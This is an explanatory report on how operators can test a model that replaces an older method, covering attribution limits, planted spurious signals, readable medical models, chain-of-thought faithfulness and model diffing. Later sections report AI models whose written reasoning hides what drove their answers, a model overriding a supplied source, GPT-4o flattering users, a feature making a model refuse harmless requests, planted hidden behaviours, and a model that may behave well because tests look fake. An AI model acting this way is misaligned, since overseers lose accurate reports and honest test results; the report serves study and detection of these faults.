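The main limitation of reviewing disagreements is that it never shows errors both methods make. In the plant's labelled test, the model got 700 alarms wrong and the rules made the same mistake on 500 of them, so the review would show only the other 200. This doesn't matter to an operator worried only about new errors, because the shared errors are old ones. But staff may have been catching the old errors by watching the rules' behaviour, and may stop once a supposedly better model gives the same answer.

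To find shared errors, the engineers can have someone check a random sample of the alarms on which both methods agree. A sample of 300 would contain about 16 errors at the plant's rates. Looking for cases where a second learned model disagrees with the first takes less work but tends to find fewer errors than one might hope. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned weather models tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they had trained on the same data. It is more useful to check against a source with different weaknesses, such as a later inspection, a direct measurement or a person who hasn't seen either answer.

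## What explanations of a model's outputs can and cannot show

Tests and expert reviews can find an error only after it has happened, but an explanation of the model's outputs could in principle give an earlier warning. Suppose the chemical plant's engineers learned that their model dismisses some alarms because of the sensor's serial number, which the old rules never used. They would have found a likely source of new errors before it caused the model to dismiss a serious alarm.

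Researchers have built separate procedures to explain a black-box model's outputs after training. These post hoc explanations can be wrong about the model, which is why Rudin recommends interpretable models instead.

### How the main methods work

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts are columns in a table or pixels in an image. For images, the program usually displays the scores as a heatmap.

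The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output as one input changes and the others stay fixed. For example, a toy alarm model might calculate a danger score as 3 × pressure × temperature, with both readings running from 0 (normal) to 1 (high). When both readings are 1, the danger score is 3 and the gradient for each reading is also 3.

Integrated Gradients compares the case with a baseline, such as an all-black image or, here, both readings at 0. It moves from the baseline to the case in a straight line and averages the slope along the way:

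attribution of a feature = (its value − its baseline value) × average slope along the line.

The slope for pressure is 3 × temperature, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. Pressure and temperature therefore get 1.5 each, which adds up to the whole danger score of 3.

SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. It switches the features from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each switch causes. Switching pressure first leaves the danger score at 0, because the temperature is still 0, and switching it second raises the score by 3, so the average is again 1.5. In practice, the baseline is usually a sample of the training data, and a program estimates the average because there are too many orders to try them all.

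Concept tests check whether a model uses a concept that a person can name, such as stripes. In the best-known test, TCAV, the user supplies pictures that show the concept and random pictures that don't. A program finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets. It then counts how often a small step in that direction raises the model's score for a given class. If a step towards "stripes" raises the zebra score for nearly every zebra picture, the model probably uses stripes to recognise zebras.

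Training-example ranking links an output to the training data that most influenced it. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much the model's loss on a case would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight in training. A radiologist puzzled by a diagnosis could look at the most influential scans and might find that they were mislabelled.

### What an attribution score leaves open

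People often use an attribution score to predict how changing an input would change the model's output. If income has a positive score in a loan decision, they conclude that a higher income would help the applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this conclusion isn't safe for SHAP, Integrated Gradients, or any other method that shares two of their properties.

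The first property is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

sum of the scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

The second is linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

With a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness alone means the feature's score must be f(1) − f(0). Four simple models show how little we can learn from that score about a model's behavior near 1.

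| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| g rises at slope 2 until x = 0.75, then falls at slope 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| h rises at slope 2 until x = 0.5, then falls at slope 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| k stays at 0.75 until x = 0.75, then equals x | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | +1 |

The output of g rises to 1.5 and then falls by 0.5, ending at 1, as the output of f does. Both models get a score of 1, yet raising the input slightly above 1 increases the output of f and decreases the output of g. The score would therefore mislead an applicant assessed by g, though not one assessed by f. The model h has a score of 0 although its output is falling steeply. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who, in a study of cancer trials, took scores near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on survival. Different scores don't prove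 different behaviour either, since k behaves exactly like f near 1 but gets a quarter of the score.

The problem remains when there are more features. A rich class of models includes some that depend on only one feature, and for those models, linearity and completeness together reduce the problem to the one-feature case.

The theorem turns this into a limit on any decision based on the scores. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near some case, such as rising or falling. Call the user's worst chance of recognising the first behaviour, over all models that have it, the specificity, and the worst chance of recognising the second the sensitivity. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. For any method that is complete and linear, and any way of using its scores,

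specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which is no better than the coin.

The proof assumes that the input can vary over a range around the case, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain ones that behave in any chosen way near the case and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Common neural networks meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

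The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete and depends only on how the model behaves at the case itself. For a small enough change in the input, the gradient always distinguishes a sensitive model from an insensitive one. It doesn't guarantee this for a larger change, since the slope may be different away from that point.

That result covers the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like g. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each from different random starts. They changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test, both on whether the output would rise or fall and on whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and two related local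 methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result probably matters less in practice, because the tests treated each pixel as a separate feature and few operators care about the effect of a single pixel.

They also proved a result about averages for a family of simple curves, ax^n − x with a drawn at random. At x = 1, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. (This requires baseline values that average zero or something close to it, which the proposition as printed doesn't mention.)

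### Changing the input and running the model again

An operator who wants to know how a model responds to a change can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and calculate how many runs it takes. Suppose the output never changes faster than a slope of L, and the user looks for an effect of size ε when a feature changes by up to δ. If n randomly chosen changes are tried, then

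chance of missing the effect = (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With a slope limit of L = 1, an effect of 1 percent and changes of up to 5 percent, each run has a 40 percent chance of revealing the effect, so five runs find it 92 percent of the time. This works because the limit on the slope prevents a large effect from being confined to a tiny part of the range. If the effect may depend on several features at once, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark. A computer can often do that many in minutes, but the guarantee depends on L, which operators of real networks seldom know.

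This approach also works on the old method, so someone replacing it can compare the two directly. The plant's engineers can raise the pressure reading in small steps and run each version of the alarm through both the rules and the model. If the rules forward every alarm above some pressure, but the model starts dismissing them again at still higher pressures, the engineers have found a new error that no attribution score for the model alone would have revealed.

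In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) tested a network that recognises objects in photographs. They took pictures containing both a tennis racket and a person, covered the person with a grey box, and found that the network changed its answer about the racket 63 percent of the time. The network recognised 86.6 percent of rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2 percent in pictures without them. A person sorting the same photographs would be unlikely to miss a racket just because there was nobody in the picture.

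In one picture, the heatmap suggested that the network was not using the person to detect the racket. But the network missed the racket when the person was removed, and it still reported a racket when the racket was removed instead.

Plumb and colleagues' program tried every pair of labelled objects, so they didn't have to suspect people in particular. It ranked the pairs by how often hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other. They also found that some objects make the network less likely to report others. For example, a cat makes it less likely to report a tie. The search requires someone to have outlined every object in the pictures beforehand, and it would miss a pattern in the lighting or the sharpness of the background. Grey boxes are also unusual in photographs, so some answers may have changed because of the box rather than the object it hid.

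### Planted signals

To test whether explanations reveal a spurious signal that nobody suspects, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by planting the faults. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays from which a model estimates bone age. To all the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

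They confirmed that the model had learned the shortcut with what they call the spurious score. It starts from images that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the chosen class:

spurious score = share of those images that move to the chosen class when the signal is added.

A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. The score tests the model directly, without an explanation method.

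The researchers then compared heatmaps in three ways, using an index of visual similarity. The first measure takes a tagged image and compares the spurious model's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag. A high value means that the method finds a known signal. The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without a tag and compares the heatmaps of the spurious and normal models. A high value is bad here, because a faulty model then looks like a sound one. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps on a tagged image, where a high value means that the sound model looks faulty. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

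| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backprop (a modified gradient) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the spurious model relied on it. But they also tended to mark the tag for the normal model, which did not use it, so an engineer who saw a bright tag on the heatmap could not be sure which kind of model she had. Guided Backprop was best at finding the known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. No method reliably revealed the blur.

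The middle column is harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the heatmaps give no sign of an unknown tag. By their own scale, though, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods produced rather different heatmaps for the two models even when no tag was present. But in practice an engineer has only one model and one heatmap. She has no sound version of the model to compare it with, and she does not know what a sound heatmap would look like.

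Concept tests raised fewer false alarms. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur. It did not flag the normal models as faulty. When the researchers left the planted signal off the list of concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts did not reveal that the model was faulty. Training-example ranking pointed to tagged training images, but only if the user already knew to ask about a tagged case.

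The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to judge models that identify dog breeds. Participants saw a model's predictions, alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals but did not tell the other group.

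People who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. Among people who had not been warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered this to 3, while the normal model stayed at 4. This is a small improvement, but a rating of 3 would stop few people from installing the model. With training-example ranking, the median was 3 for both models, so people became warier but were no better at telling the two apart. Only people who had been warned and also saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2.

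These experiments support using an explanation to follow up a suspicion about something visible, such as a hospital tag. The user should generate the explanation from an image that contains the suspected signal, and for the class that the signal is supposed to favour. But the user can also cover the tag, or paste it onto other images, and count how often the model's answer changes.

### Information that people cannot see

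Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that this verdict was too harsh. They objected that similarity values for different kinds of explanation can't be compared because they have different units, and that even an explanation made of pure noise can get fairly good values. In one of their tests, a random heatmap scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where an ideal one scored 1.

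The Explainer Divergence Score replaces the human reader with a classifier. The experiment used 100 spurious and 100 clean networks for each planted signal. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was then tested on whether it could tell which kind of network an explanation came from, using the remaining 60. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and means that the explanations contain nothing the classifier could use.

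The classifier identified spurious networks from Integrated Gradients heatmaps with 99 to 100 percent accuracy on a collection of simple coloured 3D shapes and 72 to 83 percent on a collection of flat shapes. Across the two collections, its accuracy was 68 to 89 percent with influential training examples and 57 to 74 percent with a method that extracts concepts. It often succeeded even on images that contained no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person sees nothing odd in the heatmap.

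So the explanations do contain traces of the shortcut, and Adebayo and colleagues' participants failed partly because people can't see those traces. This gives an operator little practical help, because the classifier was given examples of networks with exactly the fault it was looking for. An operator who could produce 70 such networks would already know what the fault was. The images were also far simpler than an X-ray. An operator would need a classifier that could recognise an unfamiliar shortcut after training on known ones, and whether that is possible remains an open question.

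### How a readable model exposed the asthma rule

In the standard example of a bad reason that people caught in time, a pneumonia model treated asthma as a good sign. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case. In the mid-1990s, an American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, a network had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

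The project also tried a method that learns written rules. It was less accurate, but the researchers could read one of its rules, that asthma lowers the risk of death. They reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same records. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't know what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get faster care and so look safer in the records than they are. The project used logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but could be corrected by changing one weight.

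Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and fitted a more accurate kind of readable model:

log-odds of death = constant + one curve for each feature + a few terms for pairs of features.

The model adds the contributions of 56 terms to get the log-odds, a way of expressing a probability, and each term can be drawn as a graph. It scored 0.857 on the same ranking measure, higher than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), a common black-box method. The asthma graph again sloped the wrong way. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two problems nobody in the first project had noticed. The researchers suspect the same cause, since people with these conditions may see a doctor sooner and get more aggressive treatment.

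In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the AAAS abstract of a later talk, Caruana and his colleagues write that the 1990s network had probably learned similar errors about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew, because the rule-learning method happened not to produce rules about them. If the project had fixed the asthma error and used the network, the other errors would have remained.

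The readable model worked here mainly because its graphs are the model itself. Its asthma graph shows exactly the risk that the pneumonia model assigns to asthma, whereas a heatmap summarises a network and may misrepresent it. The model has only 56 terms, so a doctor who has read them all has seen everything it does. The form of the data also made the error easier to find, because asthma was a named column, while a tag on an X-ray is just some bright pixels. The readers also knew enough medicine to see that the slope was wrong.

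Direct testing would probably have found some of the same faults in the neural network. An engineer could have taken each patient with asthma, changed the entry to "no" and watched the predicted risk go up. (The impossibility theorem doesn't cover a yes-or-no entry, because such an entry has no range around it.) With only 46 columns, she could have tested every one this way and shown a doctor the surprising results. But she could not have told the doctor that the list was complete, because a network may also depend on any of the 1,035 pairs of columns, or on larger combinations, which are far more numerous.

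Even a readable kind of model can be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also built one with 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than trying to read the whole model. This explains those patients' scores but would miss a dangerous term that affects other patients.

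Deleting a problematic variable can make the problem harder to detect. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Caruana recommends keeping as many variables as possible in the model during training. If developers remove asthma too early, the model can learn the same pattern from correlated variables, such as inhaler prescriptions, and developers will have no asthma graph in which to see it.

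Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for a health insurer but not for deciding on treatment. An explanation can show that a model uses asthma in this way, but only someone who knows what the prediction is for can judge whether it should.

### When a language model writes out its reasons

Developers train many language models to write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought. This reasoning is appealing as an explanation because it is in plain language and comes with every answer. If a model replaces a claims clerk, a supervisor can read its reasoning as she would read the clerk's notes. The reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

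Researchers often test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking it a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user believes it is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint must have caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Using this method, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an explanation's length and detail are not evidence that it is faithful.

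*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied with the kind of hint. It was 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 percent for those that suggested the user's own opinion.

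The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three classifiers gave rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. Models differ from one another by much more than 12.9 points, so the range across models is informative even if any single figure is doubtful. An operator can't assume that one model's rate applies to another.

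Young counted keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. A supervisor who sees only the final answer will therefore miss most of the cases that the full reasoning would have revealed. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in more detail. Young interprets it as the models suppressing what they have recognised, but a keyword count cannot prove this.

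Similar faults also appear without an artificial cause such as a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models answered yes both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?", and gave reasoning for each answer. The paper tests explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. It reports cases in which the reasoning contains nothing false but leaves out an important part of the decision. In its tests on the model Qwen3-8B, interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal values, brought no improvement, even with written reasoning switched on.

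The written reasoning does influence the answer, however. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a thought into the models' reasoning, such as a resolution to avoid mentioning Lincoln. The answers changed, but the models usually did not disclose the reason. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in 35.3 percent of cases when the inserted thought was plausible and in 5.1 percent when it was extreme. An operator who asks a model afterwards why it gave an answer may therefore get a less accurate account than the original reasoning does.

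*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may not be able to do a long calculation without recording the intermediate results. Even then, the written steps are not always the ones that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes "silent errors" in mathematics problems, where a model makes a mistake in a written step and still reaches the right answer without mentioning any correction, so a supervisor checking the steps would reject a correct result.

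The reasoning can also look responsible while the model does something other than its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that models told to work from a supplied document sometimes departed from it. In 65.1 percent of the reasoning texts from a version of Claude Sonnet, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an answer that did not follow it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and depart from its content without comment. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful to the source in 81.3 percent of cases. A clerk who summarises a complaint may think it is nonsense but will normally still report what it says, so an office that replaces the clerk with a model could see a new kind of error. A supervisor who knew the instruction could spot the error in Claude's reasoning, but to find GPT-4o's she would have to compare the summary with the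 complaint.

A model's reasoning can help reveal a systematic fault even when acknowledgement rates are low. Suppose a shortcut drives ten of the answers that a supervisor reviews, and the model mentions it 25 percent of the time, independently in each case. She then has a 94 percent chance of seeing it mentioned at least once. It therefore helps to read the reasoning on many cases, even though the lack of a mention in any one case proves little. This approach is much less reliable if the model almost never mentions a certain kind of influence. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. At 2 percent, the supervisor's chance drops to 18 percent.

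Faithfulness is also different from correctness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares measures of unfaithful reasoning with whether the answers were right, and finds no consistent link across models and sets of questions. One measure rose with the model's uncertainty about its final answer, so unfaithful reasoning may still suggest that a case deserves a second look. But a model can describe its real reasons accurately and still be wrong, just as the pneumonia model's graphs accurately showed a dangerous rule.

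### Which questions an explanation can answer

Explanations are most useful for finding out what information a model uses. Operators replacing an old method mostly ask about errors, which they can usually check more directly.

| Operator's question | Can an explanation answer it? | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a visible signal that we already suspect? | Partly. Heatmaps and concept tests can support the suspicion, but heatmaps also mark signals the model ignores. | Add or remove the signal and count the changed answers. |
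| Does it use a signal that nobody has thought of? | Not reliably. A person may see nothing odd in the explanation. | Test on data from other places and equipment, and look for groups with many errors. |
| Would the output rise or fall if this input changed? | The gradient can answer for a very small change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't in general. | Change the input and run the model again. |
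| Did bad training data cause this output? | Training-example ranking can suggest which examples to inspect. | Correct or remove the examples and retrain. |
| Does the model contain a dangerous rule? | Yes, if the model itself is readable, small enough to read in full, and the reader knows the field. | For a black box, change each input in turn, though this can miss combinations. |
| Did a language model really answer for the reasons it wrote down? | Often not. A stated bad reason deserves attention, but a missing one proves little. | Change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes. |
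| Is this particular answer right? | No. Accurate reasons can accompany a wrong answer. | Compare it with a measurement, an inspection or an independent judgement. |
| Will the model fail where the old method succeeded? | No. An explanation covers one model and contains nothing about the old method. | Run both methods on the same labelled cases. |

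## Comparing two models to find unlisted differences

An operator replacing a method wants to know what will change, but an explanation describes only one model. If the old method is also a neural network, researchers can compare the two networks directly to find systematic differences without listing in advance what to look for. They call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines differ between two versions of a program. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, flatter its users too much. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that diffing might have caught the change before release, though nobody has shown that it would have.

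### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (2,880 per token in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B). Anyone who has the model can record these numbers, but a single number means little on its own because it is involved in many unrelated concepts. Researchers assume instead that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across all the numbers in the list, and that a network uses more of these directions than the list has numbers.

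A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the patterns. It turns the activations into a much longer list of values, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the few that are not:

activations ≈ (strength of feature 1 × its direction) + (strength of feature 2 × its direction) + …

A feature here is a pattern inside the network, not an input such as a patient's age. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations accurately while using only a few features at a time. Many of these features stand for something a person can name, such as legal language or talk of baking. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary.

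### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both networks, because if each had its own, nobody would know which features in one corresponded to which in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken first ran the same 100 million or so tokens of web pages and chats through two models and recorded the activations in a middle layer of each. The models sometimes split words differently, so "1989" might be one token for one model and "198" and "9" for the other. A program therefore matched up the stretches of text and used the activations at the end of each.

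For every token, the crosscoder calculates a strength for each of 131,072 features from both models' activations and keeps only the strongest 200 or so. It then rebuilds each model's activations from these strengths, using a separate direction for each feature in each model. Training adjusts the directions until the rebuilding errors for both models are small.

Suppose a feature has the direction a in model A and b in model B. If it helps to rebuild only model A, training leaves b close to zero. Researchers therefore calculate

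relative length = length of a / (length of a + length of b).

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, a value near 1 means only A does, and a value near 0 means only B does.

To find out what a feature means, a program collects the ten passages that activate it most strongly, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. A separate query tests the description by having a language model pick out the passages that fit it from a set of those ten and ten random ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept a description if at least 80 percent of these choices are right.

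The last step, called steering, tests whether the feature affects what the model does. While the model is writing, the researchers add the feature's direction to the activations to strengthen the feature, or subtract it to weaken the feature. If strengthening a "baking" feature makes the model bring up oven temperatures when someone asks what is on its mind, the feature influences its output.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features exclusive to one model, which are the ones an operator most wants to see. Training favours shared features because each one reduces the error for two models at once, so the crosscoder learns exclusive features late or not at all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a further distortion. In earlier work, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. An artificial test with 700 known factors produced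 the same gap when the dictionary had 1,024 features, but the gap disappeared with 4,096 features and 450 factors. With a small dictionary, the crosscoder apparently learns an exclusive feature only if it is active very often. Some of the differences found this way can therefore come from the crosscoder and not from the models.

### Models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken countered the bias by reserving 5 percent of the dictionary for each model and leaving 90 percent shared. A feature reserved for one model can't help to rebuild the other. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did but generally raised more false alarms. The researchers think the extra false alarms are worth accepting, since people can check only the differences the method flags.

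The researchers then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Llama has no direction matching this feature, though it may still encode information about the Party's positions. Llama also had an exclusive feature, for American superiority.

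When the researchers compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Earlier work had led them to expect political features, but not this one. When they strengthened it, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the refusals stopped, though the model then mostly made up the copyrighted text instead of reciting it. An office that switched from the DeepSeek model to GPT-OSS would want to know about this feature, because the new model might refuse requests that the old one handled.

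These are the best finds among about 13,000 features in the two reserved parts of the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of those features reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. To decide which to examine, they had a language model flag feature descriptions that suggested censorship, deception, violence or other possible harm. So although the crosscoder learns its features without a list, people still use something like one to choose which features to read. A feature connected with leaving out the word "not" would probably sound harmless, so a clinic could easily overlook it.

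The results also vary from run to run. When the researchers trained the same crosscoder from three random starts, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one only twice. If each run has a two in three chance of finding a feature, three runs will find it at least once 96 percent of the time, so repeating the search is worthwhile. Each comparison took about a day on three high-end graphics processors to record the activations, another day on one processor to train the crosscoder, and around 500,000 queries to a commercial language model. A clinic probably couldn't afford this, though a large company could.

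The features also don't always fall into clear groups. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. The crosscoder accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in the activations, but its features did not divide clearly into those shared by both models and those exclusive to one. The number of differences found then depends on where someone sets the cut-off.

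### Small changes after further training

Operators often face a smaller change, called fine-tuning, in which a supplier trains the existing model further on a narrow set of examples. The two versions are then nearly the same inside, and the change adds so little to the rebuilding error that an ordinary crosscoder tends to ignore it. Jiralerspong and Bricken's design also had trouble with such pairs in early tests.

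Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, train the crosscoder on the change itself. They reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the training error that only the remaining features can reduce:

added error = ‖(new activations − old activations) − change predicted by the unshared features‖².

They also look for text likely to show the change. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the old model answer half and the new model answer the other half, and run all the answers through both models.

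The researchers tested this on ten models with deliberately planted changes. Two models had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six had trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports and had become harmful more generally. For each model, the researchers examined only the three unshared features that ranked highest on relative length.

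Delta-Crosscoder recovered the planted change in all ten models. An earlier method, which reserves part of the dictionary for shared features but does not train on the change, recovered six. Two simpler crosscoders recovered four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them). The baking result is especially convincing because the old model's output correctly rejected the claim that bakers recommend 450°F, but supported it when the researchers strengthened the feature. The evidence for the cat feature is weaker, because steering had inconsistent effects unless the prompt was about favourite animals.

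Finding all ten changes doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate. A method that missed a quarter of such changes would still find all ten about 6 percent of the time, and six of these ten were variations on one theme. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. In a stricter test, they gave a language model the passages that activated a feature and two steered answers, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. This worked about as well as a rival method that questions the fine-tuned model interactively, except in the cat case, where the rival did better.

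To test whether the method reports differences that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model. Every unshared feature had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. This is an easy test because identical networks have identical activations on the same text. An operator would rather know how often the method raises an alarm after harmless fine-tuning. The paper's "false positive" rates for whole methods don't measure this, because they count the models in which a method failed to find the planted change, which are misses.

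### Comparing only the outputs

Researchers can also compare two models by examining what they write. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and looked for differences using two methods. In the first, a language model read each pair of answers and listed how they differed. A program then grouped similar remarks, and a language model summed up each group in a sentence such as "Model A uses more tables". In the second, a third model fitted with a sparse autoencoder processed both sets of answers, and a program picked the features whose frequency differed most between the two sets.

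A language model then judged each finding on 500 new prompts, using two measures:

frequency = share of prompts on which the described difference appears

accuracy = share of those prompts on which it points to the right model.

Keeping accuracy and frequency separate matters for rare errors. One of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. The finding that it gave harmful advice was 100 percent accurate but applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4 percent). A single combined score could have ranked this finding below a trivial difference in style.

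The two methods did about equally well on both measures, and other language models rated their findings about equally interesting. The simple descriptions were usually easier to use. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model described the newer preview as using tables to organise information, whereas the autoencoder method found more "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". A direct count confirmed that both were right, as the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. A person reading the answers might not mind, but a program built to read plain text could fail on every table.

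Another of their models had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method discovered this. The assumption rarely showed in the answers because few of the prompts could bring it out. But the descriptions did reveal a difference in invented facts, which nobody had planted. This difference was noticeable on 26.5 percent of the test prompts, and it correctly predicted which model was fine-tuned 72 percent of the time. This may be the paper's most encouraging result for an operator, because the method found an unwanted side effect of training that nobody had asked about.

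A thousand prompts are too few to reveal an error as rare as the clinic's invented drugs, and even if one case turned up, it would hardly form a group. As in any test, the prompts should come from the work the model will do.

### How Anthropic compared versions of Claude

Developers can compare the internals of their own models, even when outsiders can't. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests of that model, compares an early training version with the final one. Because the two versions shared a design, Anthropic could use one sparse autoencoder for both, after checking that it rebuilt their activations about equally well. Researchers then looked for the features whose average strength rose most between the two versions on various sets of prompts.

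On invented scenarios designed to tempt the model into wrongdoing, the ten features that rose most included some that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". This suggested that the final version responded more strongly to signs that a scenario was artificial. It might therefore behave well on the tests partly because they look fake, a cue it wouldn't get in real situations.

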